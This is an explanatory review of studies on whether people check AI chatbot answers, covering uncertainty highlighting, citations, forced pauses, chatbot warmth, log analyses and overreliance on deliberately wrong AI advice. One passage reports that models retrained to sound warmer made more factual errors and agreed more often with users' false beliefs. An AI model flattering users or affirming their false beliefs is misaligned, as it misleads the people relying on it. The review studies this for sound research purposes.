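Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found a clear benefit from highlighting. They asked people to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. In their first experiment, people using an AI search tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using an ordinary search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate on most pairs. But the AI tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one vehicle, and on a pair that included that vehicle, 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine group. The two groups still rated their results as equally reliable.

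In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool. For some, the tool coloured each measurement red if the model had assigned that number a probability of 50% or less, and green if the probability was higher. Others saw only the red marks or no colours. (The researchers used GPT-3, already an old model, because OpenAI did not then provide these probabilities for newer ones.) On the hard pair, 58% of people with both colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those with red only and 26% of those with no colours.

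People did better with highlighting mainly because they asked again. Many participants began by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles. On the hard pair, 15 of the 31 who did this with highlighting then asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On an earlier pair, where the tool was right, only 5 of 24 people with highlighting did so. The red highlighting therefore prompted extra queries mostly where people needed them.

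Both this experiment and the word-level condition in the medical one used word probabilities, so the type of signal can't explain why only one of them helped, but its accuracy might. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the hard pair, so the numbers were mostly right and shown in green until that query, when errors appeared in red. The medical experiment used unaltered scores, and some participants noticed that the AI's stated certainty did not always match the quality of its answers.

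The SUV task was also simpler because the choice depended on a few numbers, so people who saw a number in red knew exactly what to look up. In a paragraph of medical prose, the shaded words may not affect whether the answer is yes or no.

Checking was also much easier. Someone who doubted a measurement could type another query and get the correct figure within seconds. In terms of the rule for when a check is worthwhile, checking took very little effort and found nearly every error, but only because the researchers had supplied the correct figures. Outside the laboratory, a second query to the same tool might return the same wrong number and leave the user more confident in it. To find out which difference mattered most, an experiment would have to vary the accuracy of the highlighting and the difficulty of checking separately.

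*Beyond "Made with AI"* gives some idea of how much the accuracy of a display matters. In its experiment, 81 people rated how factual short texts were on a scale from 0 to 10. Without any display, they gave fabricated texts an average of 6.28 and true ones 5.78. With a panel showing how many of a text's claims had been verified, such as "5/5", the averages were 3.93 and 8.08. The panel was always right because the researchers set it by hand. (People with the panel saw only one fabricated text, about matcha tea, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

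The researchers also tested the automatic score that a real panel would use. On 200 AI answers, its AUC for detecting errors was 0.535, where 0.5 is chance. The score depends partly on how many web sources support each claim, and many sources support popular misconceptions. A panel using this score could lead people to believe wrong answers as readily as the hand-set panel led them to believe right ones.

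### Citations as a cue and as a tool

A citation lets people check an answer by opening the source and comparing the two. Its presence can also suggest that the answer has support, even to people who never open the source.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so most of the increase came from having any citation at all.

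The researchers added these citations after GPT-4 had written the answers, by searching Google for related web pages. The cited pages may support an answer, but GPT-4 did not use them to write it.

For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers replaced the cited pages with ones found for other participants' questions. According to the paper's summary, even random citations raised trust, but the support for this is weak. In the main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and random ones raised it by 0.27 less, a gain of only 0.13. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The better-supported finding is that random citations raised trust less than relevant ones.

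Ding and colleagues also report that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. They counted resting the mouse on a citation number, which revealed a web address, as checking. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%, and the experiment does not show whether anyone read a source. The link with lower trust is only a correlation, since doubt may have led people to look, or an irrelevant address may have caused doubt. But people who looked at random citations did not become noticeably less trusting of the answers that followed.

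Participants may have had good reason to check so rarely. They chose their own questions, so they may already have known some of the answers, and nothing depended on their ratings. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, where people had to commit to an answer, links did lower agreement with wrong answers. A company that measured only trust would see a benefit from adding citations whether or not they supported the text, but the citations would help only the few people who looked at them.

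### Help with checking an answer against a document

Readers given a link to a long source still have to find the right passage. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people caught more of the AI's errors when they saw three paragraphs extracted from the article than when they saw another model's explanation. This may be partly because the program chose paragraphs by searching the article for the words in the AI's answer. For example, one wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. If none of the best-matching paragraphs mentions Alberta, the reader has good reason to reject the answer.

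People who saw the explanation also trusted the AI that had given the answers more. They rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people who saw the paragraphs and 4.1 for those who saw the full article. Yet they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the paragraphs or the article. People also rated the explanation more useful than the full article, although they missed more errors with it.

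Irons and colleagues compare this with earlier research on automation, in which machines that gather information tend to help people, while machines that recommend decisions can make people worse at noticing errors. The explanation argued for a particular decision instead of leaving it to the reader, as the paragraphs did.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), a study of 26 people in research roles at NASA, found that more detailed evidence doesn't always change what people do. The tool it tested breaks an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and points out claims in the papers that the answer omitted. Participants edited AI-written drafts about papers on Mars exploration, once with this tool and once with an ordinary interface that showed a source passage when they clicked a highlight.

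With PaperTrail, trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. Reliance hardly changed, at 0.75 compared with 0.73. The researchers measured reliance by how little people edited the draft:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version).

The reliance score excludes common words such as "the". If a draft has 200 other words and a participant replaces 50 of them, the score is 0.75.

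Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of change largely to time pressure and a cluttered, slow interface. They had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail scored 4.48 for usability, against 5.05 for the ordinary interface. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This fits the rule for when to check, since lower trust makes a check seem more worthwhile, but a cluttered screen and a deadline make it harder to do.

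The reliance score may also have missed some checking. One participant made no edits but asked the AI several questions to verify the draft's accuracy. Someone who compares every claim with the papers and finds nothing to correct gets a score of 1, just like someone who submits the draft unread. People clicked more with PaperTrail (an average of 12.5 times instead of 8.3), but the difference was not significant, and some of the extra clicks may have come from confusion. With only 26 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour.

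### Making people pause first

People can ignore all of these aids. Medicine uses stricter ones, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that interrupt doctors before they settle on a conclusion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether similar interruptions would stop people from following wrong AI advice.

The researchers showed 199 people photos of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI's advice was scripted to be right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one.

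Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately with an explanation, and one version added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Others had to pause, either by making their own choice before seeing the advice, waiting 30 seconds for it, or pressing a button if they wanted to see it. Each pause gives people a chance to form their own view and compare it with the AI's. In this task, that comparison was the only way to verify the advice, because the interface offered no outside source.

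| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it on which ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: picked the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: also picked the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forced pauses reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of people who picked the right ingredient. People without any AI still did much better on these meals, so many people followed advice that left them worse off even after a pause. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of pause. The button may have worked partly without prompting more checking, because people who never pressed it did not see the advice and so could not follow it.

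Across all the meals, the pauses raised accuracy by only one point, which was not a significant difference. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and people picked the right ingredient 19 points more often on those, which alone should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. This implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right, falling from roughly 72% to 67%. If both effects held for other AIs, pauses would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. These estimates are rough because the overall difference was not significant, and the loss on right advice may be smaller. But they suggest that forcing a pause before every answer from an accurate assistant could cause more errors than it prevents. A 30-second pause would also add 50 minutes to every 100 questions.

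People rated the systems with pauses as more complex than those without (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also reported slightly less trust in the systems with pauses and slightly less willingness to use them. These differences were not significant overall, but they were significant among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, whose trust averaged 3.56 with a pause and 3.89 without one. Among the others, trust was 3.93 either way. This is surprising, because one might expect people who dislike effort to object more to a system that demands it.

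Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the pauses mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, this was true for the whole task of picking both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. The share who did both rose from 2% to 11% among these people, while the rise from 3% to 6% among the others was not significant. But the pauses helped both groups avoid the AI's mistake. The share who picked the right ingredient to remove rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second.

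To limit the drawbacks, Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing a pause only when it is likely to improve the decision. A museum chatbot, for example, might answer most questions at once but ask the visitor to stop and think when its answer about Monday's opening hours was doubtful. This requires a reliable estimate of which answers are likely to be wrong. If the estimate were as weak as the score in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, the chatbot would interrupt people almost at random.

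## Checking during conversation: friendly chatbots and half a million recorded exchanges

A chatbot's manner is also part of its presentation. Many chatbots praise the question, add emojis and offer to keep talking, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether such warmth affects checking when a search engine is one click away.

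### A warm chatbot next to a search button

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned at random, and used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one for all six questions. The researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, so the facts stayed the same. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports.

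The table converts the paper's coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that people did something more often with the warm chatbot.

| | Odds ratio, warm vs neutral | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Gave the correct answer when it was wrong | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
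| Opened an ordinary website | 0.55 | 0.1 to 3.1 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.7 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | 0.49 | 0.1 to 2.5 |

People agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. For someone who was average on the other measures and whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong, the chance of agreeing with a wrong answer rose from about 35% to about 53%. This did not significantly lower accuracy, perhaps because each question had four options, and some of the people who agreed because of the chatbot's warmth might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

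The estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost the same size for right and wrong answers, but it was statistically significant only for wrong answers and narrowly missed significance for right ones. Yazan and colleagues conclude from this that warmth matters specifically when the chatbot is wrong. The simpler reading is that warmth makes people agree more whether or not the answer is right, as explanations did in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta.

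Warmth had no significant effect on checking, but the ranges in the last three rows are too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. The contrast between the chatbots was also modest, because participants found even the neutral one fairly warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, found that a health chatbot's persona affected how often people used its source pages, and that the effect on checking depended on how well people understood health information. However, the study had only 57 participants, and its two personas differed in formality as well as warmth.

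Keeping the facts fixed isolates the effect of warmth on the reader, but outside the laboratory warmth can also change the answer. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that researchers there retrained five models to sound warmer, and that the warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. A user of such a chatbot would therefore have more errors to catch and be more inclined to agree with them.

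### Some people always check, and others never do

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some of the questions. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, however, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Many of them must have been describing a judgement that their browsing doesn't show.

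The paper reports that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but this figure counts messages to the chatbot that had given the answer. About 28% of participants opened no other page, including 13% who also sent no message and about 15% who only asked the same chatbot again. By the definition of verification used here, about 72% of participants verified something.

However, people were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent more messages than usual, possibly because the chatbot could search the web when it replied again.

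Opening ordinary websites, by contrast, did not make people more accurate, mainly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question asked which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many pages credit Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study. For each question, the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, this means that d, the share of errors that a check finds, was very low.

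Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting a second AI instead, since people who visited other AI sources were more accurate. But the same people were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI sources more. Their higher accuracy seems to reflect the kind of person who consults several AIs, so the experiment gives little reason to think others would gain by doing the same.

People also opened websites about equally often whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but they checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. That belief helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones.

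Participants in this experiment probably checked more than people do in ordinary use. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew the researchers were recording the pages they visited, and they had a search button below every answer.

### Conversation and suspicion of machines

A chatbot's manner may affect people by making them forget their usual reservations about machines. Liao and Sundar tested this in a preregistered experiment with 477 people, published in 2026 as *Chat but Verify*. They measured what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A more conversational assistant weakened this belief, and people trusted its false information more.

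McVerry (2026) describes the study in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Penn State University. Participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. They sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational. Participants also saw either no verification option, a small warning icon, a button they could press to check the answer, or a button they had to press before continuing.

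The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who could press one did. In an earlier experiment, people looked at a citation for only about 10% of answers, though a dedicated button next to a single answer is much harder to overlook.

People who chose to press the button may have been more doubtful from the start. The required button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to press it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always an improvement. The results can't show whether the button would help people tell true answers from false ones or make them doubt both.

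The suspicion weakened by conversation is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a machine that cannot detect emotions might still be excellent at reporting the results of cancer trials. If people become less wary because a chatbot seems less mechanical, they are responding to something that has almost no bearing on whether its answer is right.

### What people write next

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people did in 489,283 recorded exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from ShareChat, which contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to have recorded. In experiments, by contrast, researchers choose the questions and usually ask participants for a judgement.

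A language model sorted the users' messages. If the chatbot had written that a museum is open on Mondays, "What's your source?" or "Are you sure?" would count as checking, "The website says it's closed" as challenging, and "How much are tickets?" as accepting. The main analysis covered the roughly three quarters of exchanges in which the answer contained something checkable and the user's message engaged with it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges, and Biswas and Lin call both responses scrutiny.

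"Checking" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject. It includes asking the chatbot whether it is sure, which is closer to expressing doubt than to verifying the answer. Asking takes only a few words, which may be why it was fairly common.

For each feature of the answers, Biswas and Lin estimated a relative risk ratio. To calculate it, one divides the chance that the user asks for support by the chance that the user accepts the answer, then divides the result for answers with the feature by the result for answers without it. If answers without a hedge receive 20 requests for support per 100 acceptances, a ratio of 1.10 means that hedged answers receive 22. The estimates adjust for topic, answer length, model and position in the conversation, except that those for web addresses adjust for the platform instead of the exact model.

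| Feature of the answer | Asked for support (95% range) | Disputed the answer (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1.10 (1.07 to 1.14) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.11) | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11) |
| Reference to an authority | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.35) | 1.07 (1.04 to 1.10) |
| Suggestion to check | 1.23 (1.18 to 1.28) | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Refusal | 1.83 (1.59 to 2.10) | 2.09 (1.82 to 2.39) |
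| Web address | 1.73 (1.51 to 1.99) | 1.86 (1.68 to 2.07) |

People asked for support slightly more often when answers contained hedges. This is in line with the medical search experiment, where people reported extra web searches for hedged answers, but the effect was much smaller. Hedges were also the only feature clearly linked more to requests for support than to disputes, and the difference was just 6%. That difference was larger in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where hedged answers drew slightly more requests for support and fewer disputes.

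### Confident wording in the logs

If confident wording discourages scrutiny, both of its ratios should be below 1. The ratio for requests is close to 1, with a range from 16% fewer requests to 11% more. The ratio for disputes is slightly above 1, so people contested confidently worded answers a little more often than others. On the face of it, this is evidence against the idea that confident wording makes people check less.

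It is weaker evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. The analysis compared answers in which the detector found a strong assertion, such as "I am certain", with all other answers, including plain statements. In the capital cities game, people relied on plain statements almost as often as on claims of certainty. If real users treat the two similarly, the comparison would show little difference even if both discouraged scrutiny. The detector also flagged an answer if such a phrase appeared anywhere in it, so the phrase may have concerned a side issue that the user ignored.

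Biswas and Lin found the opposite pattern when they analyzed each model in WildChat separately. Confident wording was associated with less scrutiny for six of the 11 models and with more for none. The main analysis already adjusts for the model, so differences between models don't readily explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy may come from ShareChat, which supplied 68% of the qualifying exchanges, but the researchers did not report the effect of confident wording separately for the two collections. They describe the comparison by model as exploratory and give no effect sizes for it. The logs are compatible with confident wording slightly reducing scrutiny in some settings, but they show no large effect in either direction.

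Wording also predicted users' behavior poorly. Biswas and Lin tested how well different kinds of information predicted whether a user would accept, check or challenge an answer. Features of the answer alone had an AUC of 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. The opening topic, type of request and position in the conversation had an AUC of 0.592, and everything combined had an AUC of only 0.621.

Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations, much as checking was in certain people in the warmth experiment. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). Suspicious users could produce this pattern, but so could repeated chatbot errors, which people often notice in code as soon as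 they run it.

### What the logs leave out

Biswas and Lin could not see searches outside the chat, so low scrutiny in the logs may hide careful checking. For example, a user who reads that the museum opens on Mondays and then asks about tickets counts as accepting the answer, whether or not they checked the museum's website in between. The researchers also had no record of people who read an answer and left, because an exchange was included only if another message followed. Someone with a simple factual question may well leave after the first answer.

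The logs also don't record whether the answers were right. Checking confidently worded answers less would be sensible if those answers were right more often, and harmful if they weren't. The ratios can't establish cause either, because nobody assigned the wording at random. A chatbot may hedge most on disputed questions, where people would ask for support regardless of the wording. Similarly, a web address may prompt doubts, give the user something to compare with the answer, or appear because the user had already asked for a source.

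The model's sorting adds some error. One person labeled a sample of its sorted items without seeing its labels, and agreed with 89% of its labels for checking, 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting. That review does not show how many requests for support the model missed.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026), which has the same limitations, examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced a document, an app, a piece of code or similar output. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question Claude's reasoning (3.1) or point out missing context (5.2). Anthropic acknowledges that output that looks finished may discourage questions, but also that users may have less need to ask them, because facts matter less in some of these tasks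 and people can test an app by running it.

### Authority without a source

The clearest finding in the logs is that 31.9% of the qualifying answers invoked an outside authority, with wording such as "research suggests" or "experts recommend", while 1.33% contained a web address. Answers with such wording were hardly more likely than others to include a link.

The gap of 24 to one is probably an overestimate. When a person reviewed about 20 of the answers the detector had flagged for invoking an authority, only 67% did. Applying that rate to all the flagged answers lowers the share that invoke an authority to about 21% of answers, or 16 for every answer with a web address. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw. Perplexity, for instance, keeps its sources in separate fields, and written web addresses appeared in only 0.5% of its answers. Biswas and Lin therefore searched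 those fields too. About 10% of Perplexity's answers used wording that resembled a citation, and 40% of those had no source anywhere in the record.

For a reader, an authority differs from a source mostly in how much effort it takes to check. A visitor who reads "Opening hours are on the museum's visitor page" knows where to look, even without a link, but one who reads "According to official sources, it opens on Mondays" has to work out which sources those might be. The second wording sounds better supported than a plain statement but doesn't make checking any quicker. Biswas and Lin warn that a transparency score that treated the two alike would reward a chatbot for sounding well sourced.

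Even so, the logs show no sign that references to authority discourage users from asking for support. Users asked for it slightly more often after such answers, perhaps because "research suggests" makes them wonder which research. It is more worrying when a reader takes the phrase as sufficient and moves on, but nothing in the logs separates that reader from one who had good reason to accept the answer.

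### Do people who trust more check less?

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, and found almost no relationship between how much they trusted chatbots and how much they said they double-checked the answers. Pyae asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers, and that they double-check its information before acting on it. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% range from −0.15 to 0.17. Much of the advice on designing AI systems assumes that people who trust a chatbot more will check it less.

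Pyae argues that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people carry out whether or not they expect to find an error. One participant said they usually trusted the chatbot's response but always checked it. This can be sensible, since a quick check may be worthwhile even for someone who trusts the chatbot, as in the museum example.

The result is fragile. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same rating to all ten items, the correlation moved to −0.12, with a range from −0.28 to 0.04. Someone who marks "agree" for everything appears both trusting and diligent, which pushes the correlation upwards, so −0.12 is probably the better estimate. It is still small, but it is consistent with a modest tendency to check less as trust rises. The survey also used only one question to measure each attitude, and most respondents were students, largely in technical subjects. Two thirds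 of respondents said they double-check, but people may overstate this habit, as they did in the medical search experiment.

In the browser records from the warmth experiment, by contrast, trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of whether people opened an ordinary website. By a rough conversion of the figures, people whose trust was one standard deviation below average would open one for about 72% of questions, compared with about 34% for people one standard deviation above. People with more trust were also more likely to send the chatbot another message, so some of them put their questions to the system they already trusted.

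But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, when the chatbot had already given each person three wrong answers. People who looked elsewhere had more chance to notice the errors, and may have trusted chatbots less as a result. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, trust fell among people who checked a false answer. Checking may therefore have caused some of the distrust linked to it in the browser records, but only an experiment that measured trust beforehand could show how much.

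## The film detail experiments: accepting an answer because it is there

Having an answer may discourage checking, however the answer is worded. A museum visitor with no chatbot, whose own guess about Monday is as likely to be wrong as right, would need ten minutes to search the website. With the figures used earlier, the search saves 0.5 × 54, or 27 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If a chatbot that is wrong 15% of the time has already answered, the same search saves only about 8 minutes, less than the time it takes. The visitor can then sensibly skip the search even if the answer isn't confidently worded.

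Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what people do when an answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as which pet Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. Everyone could say "I don't know", and some also had access to an AI. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

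### Six questions and the option to decline

In the first experiment, people could ask a live model, Step 3.5 Flash, each question. They answered "I don't know" 36% of the time without the AI and 6% with it, counting blank and nonsense answers as "I don't know". The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers they had saved from it. In the repeat, the rate was 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

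The other three experiments also used saved answers, and paid half the participants for accuracy. A right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and "I don't know" scored zero, as looking up the answer did in the capital cities game. Among unpaid participants in these experiments, 27.5% of answers were right without the AI and 9.2% with it.

Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without pay, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. People who decline a question presumably report low confidence, so some of this gap could arise because people with the AI declined less often. But even if everyone who declined had rated their confidence at zero, the average for the remaining answers without the AI would have been only about 36.

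The fourth experiment dropped the confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing, and reminded paid participants of the stakes at every question. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| | Said "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no pay | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| AI, no pay | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| No AI, pay | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| AI, pay | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |

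Without pay, the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. A fall in "I don't know" answers accounts for 30 of those points, and a fall in right answers for the other 17. So the AI led people to give wrong answers both to questions they would have said they couldn't answer and to questions they would have got right.

One of the 18 saved answers was acceptable (a green turtle), and another would have earned a point for anyone who copied only its first colour. Copying the AI every time would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. Unpaid participants with the AI scored 7% to 11%, depending on the experiment, so as a group they did about as well as if they had always copied it.

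Payment helped a little. In the fourth experiment, people with the AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when paid, compared with 5.3 when unpaid, and the paid group got more answers right. By the table's figures, the average paid participant would still lose about 36 cents over six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it under the payment rule, while someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

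The AI's answer affected people even when they did not seek it out. In the fifth experiment, the answer appeared automatically, and "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% without pay and from 39% to 7% with pay.

### The wording of the wrong answers

These results don't establish that availability matters more than wording, because the researchers never varied the wording. The saved answers were all plain statements, a style that players of the capital cities game trusted almost as much as claims of certainty. Many also included invented details. One answer gave Asenath a pet falcon and added that it appears with her in several scenes. None opened with anything like "I'm not sure, but", so the experiments can't show whether a hedge would have led more people to answer "I don't know".

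Declining to answer is also different from checking. Someone who says "I don't know" may look the answer up or may not care, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone consulted another source. The capital cities game has the same ambiguity, although Blanchard and colleagues classify it as measuring verification.

### What engineered errors can show

Using wrong answers made it easier for the researchers to tell blind acceptance from sensible reliance. When an AI is usually right, replacing "I don't know" with its answer is sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such reliance cannot explain their result, because the tool was unreliable.

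Nobody told the participants that the researchers had chosen questions that the AI would tend to get wrong, and the paper describes no feedback from which they could have learned it. Under the payment rule, someone whose usual chatbot is right nine times in ten would expect to earn 8 cents per question by copying the AI's answer and nothing by declining. Copying would therefore be a reasonable choice, even though it turned out badly. Still, the experiments show that people seldom recognised the errors from the answers themselves and felt much surer while making them.

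Most everyday AI answers are right, so copying them can give better results than working alone. Suppose an AI answered 100 questions as hard as those in the fourth experiment and got 90 right. People who copied every answer would get 90 right and 10 wrong. At the rates seen in that experiment, unpaid people without an AI would get about 28 right and 40 wrong and decline to answer the rest. On questions this hard, copying produces fewer wrong answers than working alone if the AI is right more than about 60% of the time.

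The harm comes from the ten remaining errors. A person who would once have realized they didn't know the answer now holds a wrong belief with some confidence and has less reason to look it up. How often people would catch such errors from a usually reliable AI is untested. Stronger models are already more reliable on these questions. In July 2026, the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about a character's car, but were often right on the others.

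### Seeming confident without saying anything

People may also assume that an AI is confident before it has expressed any confidence. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments in which people watched others make choices. In the first, an agent had to choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Participants saw only the agent's choice and how long it took, then rated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as either another person or a robot, but generated the choices and response times in the same way for both.

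| Task and description of the AI | Perceived confidence of the person | Perceived confidence of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, robot with human-like timing | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Finding a pattern, robot with machine-like timing | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Finding a pattern, "computer algorithm" | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 59.1 | 63.2 |

The gap was largest when people began watching and shrank as they saw more choices, including mistakes. The fifth experiment instead measured whether participants took advice. When an adviser disagreed with them, they changed their answers more often if they believed the adviser was an algorithm.

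In the sixth experiment, the person and the AI judged which emotion a face showed, and participants rated them about equally confident overall. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at spotting patterns but not at reading emotions. They tested the role of such beliefs in the last experiment, where participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. The two algorithms then performed equally well, but participants still rated the first as more confident (58.9 compared with 55.1).

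So beliefs about ability can cause the illusion, though perhaps not all of it. A 25-point difference in accuracy produced a gap of about four points, less than half the gap between the AI and the person in each of the first three experiments. Either people expect AI to be far better than humans at these tasks, or something else adds to the effect.

These experiments did not measure checking, and most gave people no advice to accept or reject. But they suggest that a plain statement could sound more confident from a chatbot than from a person. The illusion might also affect how often people consult an AI, since earlier research reviewed by Colombatto and colleagues found that people are more willing to seek advice from advisers who seem confident.

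### Speed as a sign of confidence or effort

Where response times varied, people judged faster choices to be more confident. In the first experiment, speed mattered more for the robot than for the person. Inferring confidence from speed is reasonable with humans, who tend to hesitate when unsure, but a computer's delay may have nothing to do with doubt.

With chatbots, a delay can have the opposite effect. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their thinking, participants often took thinking time as a sign of effort. Those whose chatbot offered expert suggestions also described trusting it more. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that modest delays could make answers seem more valuable. Trust stayed high even when replies took 20 seconds, but waits that long frustrated some people and did not make the answers seem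 more thoughtful.

The findings may be compatible because the tasks differ. A quick choice between two images suggests the answer was obvious, while a pause before a paragraph of advice suggests care. If so, a chatbot could gain credibility from either a fast or a slow reply, and its speed wouldn't help the reader decide whether to check the answer.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, say people are "surrendering" to AI when they adopt its answers with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, to support one's own reasoning. Their three preregistered experiments used seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In a typical puzzle of this kind, five printers take five minutes to print five posters, and people must work out how long 100 printers take to print 100. Many people say 100 minutes, but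 the answer is five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short rationale. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when set to be wrong. They also reported more confidence overall (77.0%, compared with 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

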